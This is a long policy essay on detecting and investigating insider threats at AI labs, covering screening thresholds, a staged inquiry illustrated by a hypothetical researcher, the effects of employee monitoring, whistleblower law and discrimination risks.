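How much evidence a lab should demand depends on what its mistakes cost. The standard rule, which the National Research Council sets out for medical diagnosis and security screening, is to act if:

likelihood ratio > odds against compromise × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

A miss could be very expensive if it led to the theft of model weights. Suppose such a theft would cost the lab $200 million, one compromised employee in a hundred would succeed in taking the weights, and acting on the warning would prevent half of these thefts. A miss then costs $1 million on average. If an analyst's check of an innocent person costs $2,000, the threshold is 999 × 2,000 / 1,000,000, or about 2. The work sign, at 16, is well above the threshold, so the check is easily justified.

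Suspending an innocent researcher might cost $500,000 in lost work. The threshold for a suspension is then about 500, and two independent signs reach only 256. But if one compromised employee in ten could take the weights, the threshold would fall to 50. Two independent signs would then be enough, but two overlapping signs, at 43, would not.

All of these costs are guesses, and changing one of them reverses the second result. The National Research Council advised against using such calculations to decide policy on polygraph screening, partly because nobody can measure staff morale and a slightly better chance of catching a spy on the same scale. The formula can still help two people find out what they disagree about. It also shows that a cap on how much data anyone can remove, besides preventing theft, lets the lab demand stronger evidence before it disrupts someone's work, because a miss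 would do less harm.

The possible loss also affects how long a lab should wait for further signs. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026) models decoy files that malicious insiders open five times as often as innocent colleagues. To catch 99 percent of the malicious insiders, a lab that acted the first time someone opened a decoy would wrongly flag at least 63 percent of innocent staff in the settings the paper compared. Waiting for a second opening cut this to 28 percent, and waiting for a third cut it to 16 percent or less. But when delay did enough harm, acting at once led to a smaller total loss despite the extra false alarms. This favours an immediate automatic block on an unusual transfer of weights, but not an immediate accusation because of poor work, where waiting a few more weeks for evidence would do little harm.

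A security team may instead set its threshold by how many people it has time to check. If it picked 20 of the example's 254 flagged employees at random, it would have a 28 percent chance of reaching at least one of the four compromised ones. Ranking them by score improves on this only if the score is good. A team that works this way should estimate how many culprits it will miss, because otherwise that number will depend on its staffing budget without anyone noticing.

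The work that alerts create for investigators is hard to count. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) set thresholds in simulated companies to allow ten false alarms a day, and found that a threshold fixed in advance produced more than ten on some days. Its recommended system also opened about 113 case files a day. Only 6.6 of them involved no attack, but each real attack produced several files, one for every account it touched.

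Screening also happens more than once. If the example lab repeated it every quarter and the false alarms fell at random each time, about 925 innocent employees would be flagged at least once in a year. The real number would be lower because some of the same people would be flagged again, such as someone who is ill in both March and June.

### If a flag only starts a cheap check

Defenders of screening have a good reply to the base-rate objection, which is that false alarms matter much less if a flag leads only to a quick check that does the person no harm. Taipale (2007) made this case to the US Senate in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, which discussed searches for terrorists. He argued that a match should justify further screening but never serve as proof, and that critics wrongly assumed a single test with serious consequences for everyone it flagged.

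*Information Awareness* (Jensen, Rattigan and Blau, 2003) tested part of the argument in a simulation. The program ranked people by a first, imperfect score, then adjusted each person's score using the scores of their contacts. This greatly improved accuracy, because the simulated terrorists worked in groups of five. In another version, the program gathered data on contacts only for the top 2 percent and the people linked to them. This version was less accurate but needed the complete records of only about 10 percent of the population.

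At the example lab, an analyst could first compare the files each flagged employee opened with their assigned projects. This might take 15 minutes per person, or about 64 hours for all 254. If this check was as accurate as the work sign and independent of it, about 16 people would remain flagged, three of them compromised. The lab could manage that number, and it would not have to tell the other 238 that they had been flagged.

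The reply works only if the follow-up is more accurate than the first sign, or at least independent of it. The National Research Council compared screening with medicine, where a doctor can follow a doubtful scan with a more accurate test, and found that no such test existed for the polygraph. A lab is better placed because it can check its access records. But each stage also misses some of the culprits. Jensen and colleagues could recover some of the missed culprits through those culprits' contacts, but they admit that this gives almost no advantage against people who act alone, as an employee selling model weights may well do.

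The check also has to be harmless in practice. The National Research Council cites a commission on FBI security, which found that the CIA once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases. The officers were in effect suspended, sometimes for years, which severely damaged morale. Taipale concedes that every added stage intrudes further on privacy and takes more effort.

To check everyone for changes in finances, a lab would have to collect financial information about all 5,000 employees, nearly all of them innocent, before it flagged anyone. The CERT Insider Threat Center says it generally designs its detection rules for particular users or groups, because applying them to a whole company would produce too many false positives. A lab could apply the same principle by starting with the access records it already holds, and asking about money only when those records raise a specific question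 that an employee can't answer.

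## From a warning to an inquiry

Suppose Helen, a researcher, builds speech models at a large AI lab. Her experiments have finished late for two months. In April she told colleagues at lunch that she owed $70,000 and didn't know how she would repay it. In June she drives to work in a new $110,000 car. A colleague mentions all of this to Helen's manager.

Helen is still very probably innocent, because few employees are compromised and one family crisis can cause both poor work and money trouble. The lab needs a procedure that can clear her quickly if she is innocent, without alerting her if she is compromised.

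### Who decides at each step

*Ongoing Personnel Security* (2014), a guide from the UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), covers most of this procedure, from a manager's first conversation with an employee to the employee's last day. Its legal references are out of date, but most of its practical advice still applies. In January 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published guidance on setting up a review team. The agency encourages companies to choose the team's members and agree on processes before an incident happens, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New CISA Guidance Targets Insider Threat Risks*.

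A lab still has to choose which of its staff make each decision. Under the division below, people who did not raise the suspicion make the most intrusive decisions.

| Step | Who decides | What justifies it | What to write down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Receive the report | Intake staff outside the investigation team | Something that a person saw or a log recorded | Who saw what and when, and any dispute between the two people |
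| 2. Look for an ordinary explanation | The line manager, or another manager if the two are in conflict | A change at work | The work problem and any help offered, without medical details |
| 3. Treat it as welfare, performance or security | Personnel and security staff together | For security: a possible breach of a rule, or access to very valuable material | The choice and the reason |
| 4. Check records the lab already holds | The head of the insider risk programme | A question that a particular record can answer | The question, the dates covered and the result |
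| 5. Review the evidence | Security, legal and personnel staff | Access or transfers that the job doesn't explain | Evidence on both sides, the decision and any disagreement |
| 6. Limit access | The head of security, advised by the review group | A serious possible loss if the access continues | What access the lab removed, why, and a review date |
| 7. Open a formal inquiry | The general counsel, the lab's chief lawyer | Suspicion of a specific breach | The scope, the investigator and the approved methods |
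| 8. Involve the police or counterintelligence | The general counsel | Reason to suspect a crime or a foreign approach | Whom the lab contacted, when, and what it handed over |
| 9. Close the matter and delete data | The review group, with a check by the privacy officer | An innocent explanation, too little evidence, or a final decision | The outcome, what the lab keeps and when it will delete it |

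Most reports should end by step 4. An emergency can change the order. If someone is copying model weights to an outside server, the lab should block the transfer before convening the group.

### Starting with the work problem

In organisations with a good security culture, NPSA expects staff to take concerns to their line manager first. It also suggests a hotline whose staff are independent of the department that investigates reports. Whoever takes the report should separate what the colleague saw from the colleague's conclusions. For example, a colleague might say that Helen is living beyond her means because she came to work in a new car in June. Another person can confirm that she came in a new car, but the colleague is guessing about her finances.

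Her manager can then have an informal conversation with her. NPSA allows managers to ask about an employee's personal life when their work is suffering, but wants the questions to focus on performance or conduct at work. So the manager should ask why the experiments are late rather than how Helen paid for the car. The UK government's *Maintaining Security Clearances* (2015) similarly advises managers of vetted staff that a dip in performance may point to a wider problem, but that they shouldn't make assumptions and should think about support.

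For people in sensitive roles, NPSA also suggests an annual security form that asks about significant changes in their finances, for better or worse. This would be a poor fit for an AI lab because New York's credit history law may bar some of the questions, and much of the staff would have a large gain to report after a share sale.

Personnel and security staff then decide how to handle the report, and they can deal with its parts separately. Helen's late experiments are a matter for her manager and personnel. Her access to unreleased models is a reason for a short security check, which takes little effort and does her no harm if nobody gossips about it.

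NPSA advises organisations to combine personnel information on performance and welfare with computer logs and records of security breaches. It gave this advice before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, so the security team should ask the personnel department only narrow questions, such as whether Helen was on approved leave on particular dates.

### Checking records and limiting access

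The analyst should have a written question before opening any logs, because someone who browsed two years of anyone's activity would probably find something odd. For Helen, the question could be whether, since 1 April, she has opened or moved restricted material that her projects don't explain. Her debts and car don't justify reading her messages.

If the analyst finds access that Helen's job doesn't explain, the case goes to the review group. The group needs only three people, one each from security, legal and personnel, with help from an engineer who understands the files but doesn't work with Helen. CISA's *Assessing Insider Threats* also recommends involving staff who can explain the value of the data and the context of the behaviour. The legal member should check whether Helen has recently complained about safety or her manager, because an inquiry after such a complaint could be, or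 look like, retaliation.

CISA and NPSA divide the work differently. CISA suggests that a team including personnel staff, lawyers, security and IT leaders and threat analysts should run the programme, watch for threats and intervene, according to Briefly's *CISA insider-threat warning comes with an ironic twist*. In NPSA's *Security Investigations Quick Guide* (2023), a trained investigator gathers the facts and a separate disciplinary hearing decides what they prove. A lab would do better to follow NPSA on this point, because an analyst who has spent a month investigating someone may find it hard to weigh the evidence fairly.

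The group can recommend limiting Helen's access without deciding that she has done anything wrong. The Software Engineering Institute's *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* is the main guide from CERT, the Carnegie Mellon programme that studies insider threats. It describes a move from mitigating threats to managing risk. Carnegie Mellon University's *Understanding Insider Risk* (2022) gives the goal as reducing the risk to critical assets to an acceptable level. If Helen could copy model weights, an unexplained visit to the weights server might justify removing that access for a week, but it would not justify locking her out of old meeting notes.

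Suspension is a more serious step, which NPSA would consider if Helen might remove or tamper with evidence before investigators examine it. It lists restricted access or a temporary change of role as alternatives. Acas, the public body that advises on workplace disputes, publishes a *Suspension during an investigation at work letter template* (2025) that British employers can adapt. The letter tells the employee that suspension on usual pay is not disciplinary action and that the employer has reached no decision. Personnel Today warns that an unnecessarily long suspension could let the employee claim constructive dismissal, meaning that the employer's conduct forced them to resign.

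### The formal inquiry

A lab is ready to open a formal inquiry when it can write down in one sentence which rule or law it thinks Helen broke. "Helen may have copied restricted training documents without permission" is specific enough. "Helen has been behaving strangely" isn't. The general counsel should then approve each method separately:

- Reading Helen's work messages or her instructions to AI tools requires unexplained access or transfers, and the search should cover only the relevant dates and subjects.
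- Searching her desk requires a reason to believe that evidence may otherwise disappear. NPSA wants an independent person present to record what the investigators take.
- Hidden monitoring requires a specific suspicion that open methods can't resolve. NPSA would use it only on rare occasions.
- A credit report requires notice and consent, so a lab can't order one without Helen knowing that it might.

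The investigators must also decide when to interview Helen and how much to tell her. NPSA wants them to gather information, not interrogate her, and to let her bring a colleague or union official. Its quick guide adds that building rapport can help an interviewer detect deception. Labs should be sceptical of this claim. In a 2006 review of many experiments, the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people correctly told lies from truths only 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It is safer to compare Helen's answers with the logs.

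NPSA tells investigators to record every action, the reason for it and the result. Records of searches that found nothing may help to clear the employee. The investigator gives a full report to whoever will consider the findings. The disciplinary hearing then decides whether misconduct is more likely than not (the balance of probabilities). Poor work, debts and a new car fall far short of that standard. If the case is unproven, the NPSA quick guide advises no further action against the employee.

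### When to call the police

NPSA advises organisations that suspect a crime to contact the police as early as possible, because the police can advise on the investigation or take it over. CISA is less specific about timing and recommends involving outside law enforcement "in a timely manner" to stop an insider act or help build the case.

It is usually better for a lab to call law enforcement early if it suspects theft on behalf of a competitor or a foreign government. In the United States, the FBI can seek bank records and foreign evidence that the lab has no power to demand. But the lab may lose control over the timing of the investigation, and if it searches at the FBI's request, constitutional limits on government searches may apply to it. If the suspicion rests only on debts and a car, calling would expose an innocent employee to the FBI for very little reason.

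Labs with classified government contracts have less discretion. According to DCSA, the agency that runs continuous vetting, they and their cleared employees must report adverse information that could affect a person's eligibility for access to classified material. If Helen held a clearance, the lab might have to report serious debt to the government even if it had decided she only needed help. Under federal rules, contractors should not report rumour or innuendo, so a lunchtime remark would not be enough by itself.

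### Closing the matter and deleting data

If the review clears Helen, the lab should restore any access it removed and delete the copied logs and the notes about her car and debts. European law allows a lab to keep personal data only for as long as the purpose for holding it requires. An American lab must preserve relevant records if it expects a lawsuit, so its lawyers have to confirm that this duty doesn't apply before anyone deletes them.

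Deleting records of past suspicions can lose useful information. The 1996 suspicion about Ana Montes mattered four years later only because a security official remembered it. A lab can't rely on anyone's memory, but if it kept every suspicion indefinitely, it would build up files on hundreds of innocent people. A reasonable compromise is to delete details about health and money at once and keep a short entry for perhaps a year, with the date, the type of concern and the outcome. The case for keeping an entry longer is stronger if the concern was a confirmed breach of an access rule.

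### Helen's case with two endings

Suppose Helen's manager asks about the late experiments. Helen says her father had a stroke in March, she flies to see him most weekends, and she borrowed money for his care. She volunteers that she has sold some shares. The manager offers her shorter hours, but the security check goes ahead because an innocent person and a thief could both give her answer.

In the innocent version, every restricted file Helen has opened since April belongs to her speech project, and she has sent nothing outside the lab. The team that manages staff shares confirms that she took part in the May sale but doesn't give the amount. Nobody asks about the car, security closes the report that afternoon, and personnel arranges family leave.

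In the guilty version, the shares team has no record of a sale. This is weak evidence, because Helen may have leased the car or sold shares through her own broker. But the analyst also finds that on nine evenings in May, Helen opened 60 documents about the training method for an unreleased language model, a project she doesn't work on. The engineer advising the review group says 20 of them contain data-cleaning code a speech researcher might reuse, but nothing in her projects explains the other 40.

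The head of security then removes access to the files for everyone not assigned to the language model. This protects them without singling Helen out, and the lab should probably have done it already. The general counsel opens an inquiry and lets the investigator read Helen's work email and AI instructions from those nine evenings. Helen had asked a coding assistant to turn the documents into briefings for a client, and had emailed invoices to a consulting firm. She has never declared any outside work.

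The general counsel calls the FBI before anyone confronts Helen. Agents obtain her bank records through a court and find that the firm paid her $15,000 within days of each briefing. The timing of these payments is much stronger evidence than the car, which she could have bought with money from many sources.

Comparing Helen's file access with her assigned work distinguishes the two versions. The comparison took an analyst about an hour and used records the lab already held. Helen gave the same explanation in both versions, and the missing share sale had several innocent explanations. The payments emerged last, and only because the file access had justified looking further.

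Like Google's Facade, this check would miss Helen if she were selling her own speech model. The lab would have to rely on limits on what she could take out, or a record of where she sent it.

### Acting too early, too late or for the wrong reason

NPSA's *Investigation & Disciplinary* warns that overreacting to an accusation can lead to costly tribunals and resentful staff, while failing to act can teach people to ignore the organisation's security rules.

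If Helen's manager had asked her in June whether someone was paying her, she would have been insulted if she was innocent, and might have started looking for another job. If she was guilty, the question would have given her time to delete messages and warn her client. Ali Alzabarah left for Saudi Arabia after Twitter confronted him. Confronting him did let Twitter stop his access, and may still have been better than waiting. The lab should preserve its evidence and consider calling the police before anyone questions her.

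Watching for too long gives a thief more time to steal. *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (Arries, 2026) reports that CISA cites research putting the average time to contain an insider incident at 81 days. A lab could set a limit of, say, two weeks for watching a named person. After that, the review group would have to close the matter, limit access or open an inquiry. Prosecutors charged a suspect within two weeks after OpenAI found the recording device in its conference room.

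A manager who dislikes an employee can also misuse the procedure. Almost any researcher has missed a deadline or worked late at night, and a hostile manager could present either as a warning sign. NPSA wants objective checks that protect employees from managers with a grudge, and penalties for malicious reports. It also tells investigators to consider an accuser's motives, though an accuser with a grudge can still be right. The intake staff should look for an observation they can confirm with a second person or a log, and close the report if there is none. The manager should not sit on the review group or choose which logs the analyst reads.

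Resignation is another poor reason to suspect someone, particularly in an industry where researchers often move between rivals. NPSA instead asks managers to assess the risk of each departure, including where the employee is going and what they have access to. It gives three broad options: the employee keeps normal access during the notice period, works with reduced access, or leaves immediately. It advises caution with immediate departure because it can cause ill feeling, and an employee who feels badly treated may be less careful with the company's secrets.

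CISA added advice on hostile or difficult departures when it revised its guide on 9 September 2026. The guide is also meant to prevent violence, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*. For involuntary departures, Arries reports, CISA recommends removing physical and remote access according to risk, recovering equipment, and escorting anyone who returns after leaving.

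The lab should follow the same routine for everyone with similar access, including a check of recent transfers. If Helen were innocent and resigned in the autumn to care for her father, she would go through the same check, and the old report about her car would play no part in it. Skipping the routine is also risky. NPSA describes a company at an American airport that failed to collect or deactivate the passes of more than 20 former employees. One of them entered restricted areas at least twice with a colleague's help.

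### Why help with debt or stress is also security

Help with debt can remove a reason to take a bribe, and time off can help someone who is too exhausted to make good decisions. NPSA argues that people in such difficulties may be susceptible to manipulation if they have no support. In the guilty version of Helen's case, she was talking about her debts in April, before she opened any of the language model's files.

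The evidence for this comes mostly from past cases. NPSA reports that three-quarters of the insider acts in its study were committed by people who had no malicious intent when they joined. Something changed after hiring, so employers at least had time to help. The same study found that poor management could let disaffection grow and delay the discovery of insider activity. Aldrich Ames's fear of his divorce debts and MITRE's examples of spies with small debts also suggest that employers sometimes have a chance to help.

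None of this proves that support prevents betrayal. NPSA's study did not test whether support would have stopped the people in it, and Ames kept spying long after he could have paid his debts. Nobody appears to have compared similar workplaces with and without such support. Espionage is too rare for an ordinary trial to measure, but a large company could introduce debt advice at some offices before others and compare rates of expense fraud. The results would be only indirect evidence about espionage, because most people who inflate an expense claim would never sell model weights.

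Even so, a lab has good reason to offer help on the evidence available. Nearly everyone who seems to be in trouble will be innocent, and a mistaken offer of debt advice does them little harm, while a mistaken inquiry could damage their careers. Help also benefits the employee whether or not it prevents a theft.

How a lab offers help affects whether people take it. NPSA suggests a hotline could handle both reports about colleagues and requests for advice about money. Separate lines would be better, since debt advice works best away from the security team. Advisers should start each call by explaining any exceptions to confidentiality, such as a threat to somebody's safety.

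An employee who is offered a bribe or threatened needs to reach the security team quickly. The lab should promise in advance not to punish employees merely for being approached, or for taking a few days to report it. If an employee's family is under threat, the lab may also need to arrange police protection. Otherwise the employee may decide that handing over the files is safer than asking for help.

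## Security monitoring and trust

A researcher can tell her lab that a foreign agent has offered her money, which access logs would not record. She is more likely to report the offer if she trusts the security team, and heavy monitoring may reduce that trust. People in and around the AI industry disagree about how much weight a lab should give to this possible loss of trust.

### Too open or too suspicious?

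Leopold Aschenbrenner has been among the most prominent people to argue that labs are too open. In 2023, as a researcher at OpenAI, he wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". According to The Indian Express, he shared it with some board members after an outsider hacked into the company and took details about its GPT-4 model. OpenAI said the hacker had reached only Slack channels available to the whole company, which suggests that anyone on the staff could have read the same details.

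Mint reports that the FBI's director, Kash Patel, has called protecting AI secrets one of the bureau's "highest counterintelligence priorities". Phil Venables, a former chief information security officer of Google Cloud who invests in a start-up that sells insider-risk tools, argues that a handful of companies are now bigger targets because they hold so much value.

OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture because it attracts staff and helps produce ideas. *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence*, from Carnegie Mellon's CERT programme, warns that relying only on rules and monitoring can create a toxic workplace that makes insider threats more likely. In a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, thirteen current and former lab employees argued that confidentiality agreements stopped staff from speaking about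 dangers, and asked labs not to retaliate against people who did.

Aschenbrenner has reason to share that worry. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He says he had given outside researchers a harmless document about safety, and that the company also cited his security memo as a reason. OpenAI said his security concerns did not lead to his departure.

Advocates of tighter security and critics of surveillance are closer than they seem. Aschenbrenner's memo about how much a spy could learn at OpenAI is mainly an argument for restricting access, while the critics mostly object to watching people. A lab can restrict access a good deal without much monitoring of its staff.

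### What monitoring does to behaviour

In *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (2022), Thiel, Bonner and colleagues describe two studies. They first surveyed more than 100 American employees and found that monitored staff were more likely to ignore instructions, work slowly on purpose and steal office equipment. The survey couldn't show that monitoring caused this behavior, since employers may install monitoring where people already misbehave. So the researchers ran an experiment with another 200 employees. They told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance, and this group cheated more than the other half on a series of tasks.

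Thiel and colleagues think people under surveillance feel less responsible for their own conduct, because somebody else has taken charge of it. In their experiment, monitored participants cheated less if the administrator treated them respectfully and paid the promised reward.

Mellor (2022) wrote in the Fortune article *Monitoring your employees at work may actually make them slack off* that monitoring may even make people steal more. The theft finding came from the research's survey, not its experiment. The article gives no effect sizes, so the increase could be small or large.

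Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, give a better idea of how strong these links are. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, combined 70 samples. Eleven of them, with 2,815 people, measured counterproductive behaviour, which ranges from wasting time online to humiliating colleagues. The average correlation between monitoring and this behaviour was 0.09 (95 percent confidence interval 0.02 to 0.16).

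A correlation of 0.09 is a small effect. If a company monitored half its staff and ranked everyone by how often they broke rules, about 54.5 percent of the monitored staff would be in the worse half, compared with 45.5 percent of the others. The effect also varied a lot between studies. If the true effects follow a normal distribution with the spread that Siegel and colleagues estimate, monitoring was associated with less misconduct in more than a quarter of settings. Only one of the 11 samples came from a laboratory, so most of this evidence, like Thiel's survey, can't establish whether monitoring causes misconduct.

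The evidence on stress is stronger. Siegel and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.11 between monitoring and stress. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) found a correlation of 0.19, from 21 samples with 3,467 people. It also found a correlation of 0.34 between monitoring and feeling that the employer had invaded one's privacy, though this came from only four samples.

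Monitoring can also deter theft. Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to flag suspicious transactions, and found that identifiable theft by staff fell by about 22 percent. But this kind of theft is easier to monitor than a researcher describing a training method to a competitor over dinner, which leaves no record. When a waiter cancels a bill and pockets the cash, the cancellation is always recorded and his manager knows what it means.

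#### How well this applies to AI researchers

Siegel and colleagues note that even the field studies concentrated on call centres, where work is highly standardised. Half the studies date from 2009 or earlier. Nobody appears to have run a comparable study of security monitoring at an AI lab.

How monitoring affects workers also depends on the kind of monitoring. Call-centre software often gives workers feedback on their performance, and Siegel and colleagues found that monitoring had a correlation with stress of 0.27 where the system gave feedback and roughly zero where it didn't. Its correlation with job satisfaction was also more negative when workers had performance targets (−0.25) than when they had none (−0.08), although the uncertainty ranges overlap. An access log gives no feedback and sets no targets, so it may well bother people less than these averages imply. A lab loses this advantage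 if it starts counting each engineer's code changes to look for a decline.

Ravid and colleagues grouped studies by the purpose of monitoring that employees could see. One group combined loss prevention with performance appraisal, and another combined protecting people or the organisation from harm with administration. Monitoring was associated with worse attitudes in the first group (−0.20) and slightly better ones in the second (0.05). A lab's security monitoring fits both descriptions. The second figure rests on only three samples, but it suggests that a lab should explain what it is protecting and use monitoring only for that purpose.

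Researchers who care about a lab's mission may react differently to monitoring than call-centre staff do. *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct* (Burbano and Chiles, 2021) found that telling gig workers about an employer's values reduced misconduct, but the effect largely disappeared when they also learned they were being monitored. Gig workers barely know their employers, while people who have spent years at a lab might hold its values more firmly, or might take the distrust implied by monitoring more personally.

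Heavy monitoring may also put off recruits. Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance* cites an experiment by Holt, Lang and Sutton in which candidates saw a heavily monitored company as less ethical and were less likely to accept a job there. The usual justifications for monitoring did not change how ethical the company seemed. Top AI researchers can choose between several labs, which should make the effect larger, but pay could easily outweigh it.

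### Does a supportive employer have fewer insiders?

CERT's researchers recommend building perceived organisational support, which is employees' sense that their employer values their work and cares about their wellbeing. In a report from CERT's parent body, the Software Engineering Institute (2016), they tested whether this support is associated with less insider misconduct.

A survey of insider-threat specialists received usable answers from 23 organisations, one person from each. The specialists rated how supportive their employer seemed to its staff and how often employees committed theft or sabotage using computers. On five-point scales, employers that scored one point higher on support scored about one point lower on misconduct, on average. The 95 percent confidence interval for this slope ran from −2.71 to −0.41. Fair treatment was more weakly related to misconduct, with a slope of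 −0.35.

This evidence is thin. The same person rated both things, so someone who disliked their employer might have marked it down on both. Only 22 percent answered every question, and the researchers say they can't generalise because of how they found participants. The later article on positive deterrence describes the accumulated evidence as sufficient for CERT to recommend these practices. That is reasonable for practices such as fair pay and competent supervision, which are worth having anyway, but the survey doesn't show that they stop theft.

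The report also simulated a company of about 1,000 people. When employees became satisfied 50 percent faster and dissatisfied 50 percent more slowly, insider incidents over 20 years fell from about six to three. But the model assumed that incidents come from disgruntled staff, so having fewer disgruntled staff necessarily reduced incidents. The result doesn't apply to a contented researcher who sells model weights for money.

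### Colleagues as a means of detection

Colleagues can see things that software can't, such as an expensive watch or a new friend who asks odd questions. In almost 40 percent of the Defense Department cases that RAND cites, people had noticed something beforehand. In 2004 the US Secret Service and CERT published a study of 23 insider incidents in banking and finance. In 85 percent of them, somebody besides the insider knew at least part of the plan. But most of these people were accomplices or stood to benefit, and co-workers knew in only 22 percent of the incidents.

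Tips are also the most common way companies discover fraud. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' 2024 report covered 1,921 cases, and tips uncovered 43 percent of them. Just over half of the tips came from employees, so staff reports exposed roughly a fifth of the frauds. The report covers only frauds that someone eventually discovered, so these figures probably overstate how effective colleagues are at exposing fraud.

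Colleagues can help the lab detect a compromise only if they report what they notice. Suppose they see something worrying in 40 of every 100 cases of compromise. If they report half of those cases, the lab hears about 20. If a new monitoring programme makes staff so wary of the security team that they report only a quarter, the lab hears about ten. To make up for the loss, the software has to catch ten cases that colleagues would otherwise have reported. These reporting rates are invented, because nobody has measured them for espionage at a technology company.

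In a 2003 study for PERSEREC, a US military research body, Suzanne Wood and Joanne Marshall-Mies found that supervisors and co-workers in government were willing to report behaviour with a clear link to security but reluctant to report a colleague's personal problems. So a lab that asks staff to pass on gossip about debts and divorces is asking for the reports they least like to make, which are also the least useful for detecting theft. It would do better to ask them to report a few specific things, such as someone photographing a screen or asking to borrow a login.

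People deciding whether to report a colleague also consider what will happen to them. In the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's 2020 survey of American employees, 79 percent of those who had reported misconduct said they suffered retaliation. The figure is self-reported and covers misconduct in general, but a colleague who has heard stories of retaliation may well stay quiet.

Colleagues deciding whether to report a concern also think about what will happen to the other person. The Software Engineering Institute's researchers examined three insider incidents and found that relations with co-workers were poor overall in only one. Colleagues who like the person they are worried about need to believe that the lab will treat an innocent explanation fairly. *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence* recommends that investigators look for evidence against their suspicion as well as for it,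 and that employers offer confidential grievance procedures alongside punishments. A lab could also publish how many reports it received last year and how many ended with no action or an offer of help.

### Disputes over tracking software

The best-known disputes over employee monitoring at AI companies have been about productivity and training data rather than espionage. In July 2025 Business Insider reported that xAI had told the workers who help train its Grok chatbot to install Hubstaff, a program that can take screenshots and record the websites and applications they use. Some would have had to install it on their own computers. Several workers objected, and after Business Insider asked about the policy, xAI let people who were waiting for a company laptop delay the installation.

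In April 2026 Reuters reported that Meta planned to record mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots on its American employees' work computers to train AI agents. Meta said it would not use the data to assess anyone's performance. But once such a record exists, an investigator looking for the source of a leak will want to search it, and employees have only the company's promise about how it will be used.

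Employers sometimes widen their use of monitoring tools over time. Gelman and colleagues describe software that Barclays used to measure how long employees spent working at their desks. At first it gave managers anonymised figures, but the bank later extended it to track individuals. A lab can make its promises about the use of monitoring data more believable by deleting the data early, because it cannot put deleted records to a new use.

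### Leak-hunting and whistleblowers

An employee who reports a danger to the authorities may look the same as a thief in monitoring data. Suppose a safety researcher believes her lab has hidden the results of an alarming test. She has argued with her manager about the test, and she copies some of the test files and sends them to an official. A program that looks for disgruntlement, unusual copying and outside contacts would rank her near the top of its list.

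AI makes searching for leakers much faster. The Information reported in February 2026 that OpenAI's security staff used a special version of ChatGPT for this. They gave it a published news story, and it searched internal documents and employees' messages for the same information, then pointed to the people who had access to it. It is not publicly known whether this has identified any leakers. The method would work equally well whether the story was about a product launch or a suppressed safety test.

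California's SB 53 has protected some of these employees since January 2026. It forbids developers of frontier models from punishing staff who report certain dangers, or using contracts to prevent such reports. The employee must reasonably believe that the developer has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, broadly, one where a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act on the report.

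Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the lab has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

SB 53's protection has large gaps. It covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A speech researcher who comes across the hidden test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report suspected violations. SB 53 also doesn't cover contractors or disclosures to journalists, and it doesn't expressly forbid a lab from trying to identify who made an anonymous report.

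European rules are broader. The EU's Whistleblower Directive covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and since August 2026 it has applied to reports about breaches of the AI Act. Companies with at least 50 workers need an internal reporting channel and must keep the whistleblower's identity confidential. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and normally have three months to respond. The directive also protects someone who goes to the press if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report or the public faces imminent danger.

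American trade secrets law also gives people immunity if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. So the researcher who sent test results to an official may have done nothing wrong, even though the files were secret.

A lab should therefore have a lawyer outside the security team decide whether a disclosure might be protected before anyone searches for its source. If it might be, the lab should not search unless it has separate evidence of theft. The lab also needs to make sure its own logs don't reveal who used the reporting channel. If a work laptop records that one researcher opened the anonymous form at 2:14 p.m. and a report arrives at 2:31, the report isn't anonymous. An outside firm could run the channel, and the lab could tell staff to use their own phones to reach it.

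### Suspicion of foreign-born staff

Some risk indicators mostly identify immigrants. Suppose that 1,500 of the 5,000 employees in the earlier example were born abroad, and the lab flags anyone who regularly visits family in another country. If 80 percent of the foreign-born staff and 5 percent of the others make such visits, the lab flags 1,375 people, of whom 87 percent are foreign-born. Even if all five compromised employees were among them, only 0.4 percent of the flagged people would be compromised.

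Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids American employers to discriminate by race or national origin, including against foreign citizens who work in the United States. It covers more than hiring and firing. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an employee who challenges a transfer as discriminatory must show some harm, but the harm need not be significant. A lab that moved an engineer off its best project because he was born in China would take a serious legal risk.

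Some government work requires a security clearance, and export rules can require a licence before citizens of certain countries see particular technology. A lab has to follow these rules where they apply, but they limit access to specific jobs and technologies and don't justify reading the messages of everyone from those countries.

The US Justice Department's China Initiative, launched in November 2018 to counter Chinese economic espionage, shows the risk of starting an investigation from someone's connections. MIT Technology Review examined the cases in December 2021 and found that 130 of the 148 people charged were of Chinese heritage. Only 19 of the 77 cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted, but many cases were still open and some defendants were abroad.

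Several cases against academics collapsed. FBI agents followed Anming Hu, an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, for nearly two years without finding evidence of spying. Prosecutors then charged him with hiding his links to a Chinese university from NASA, and a judge acquitted him in September 2021. The government dropped its case against Gang Chen, a professor at MIT, in January 2022.

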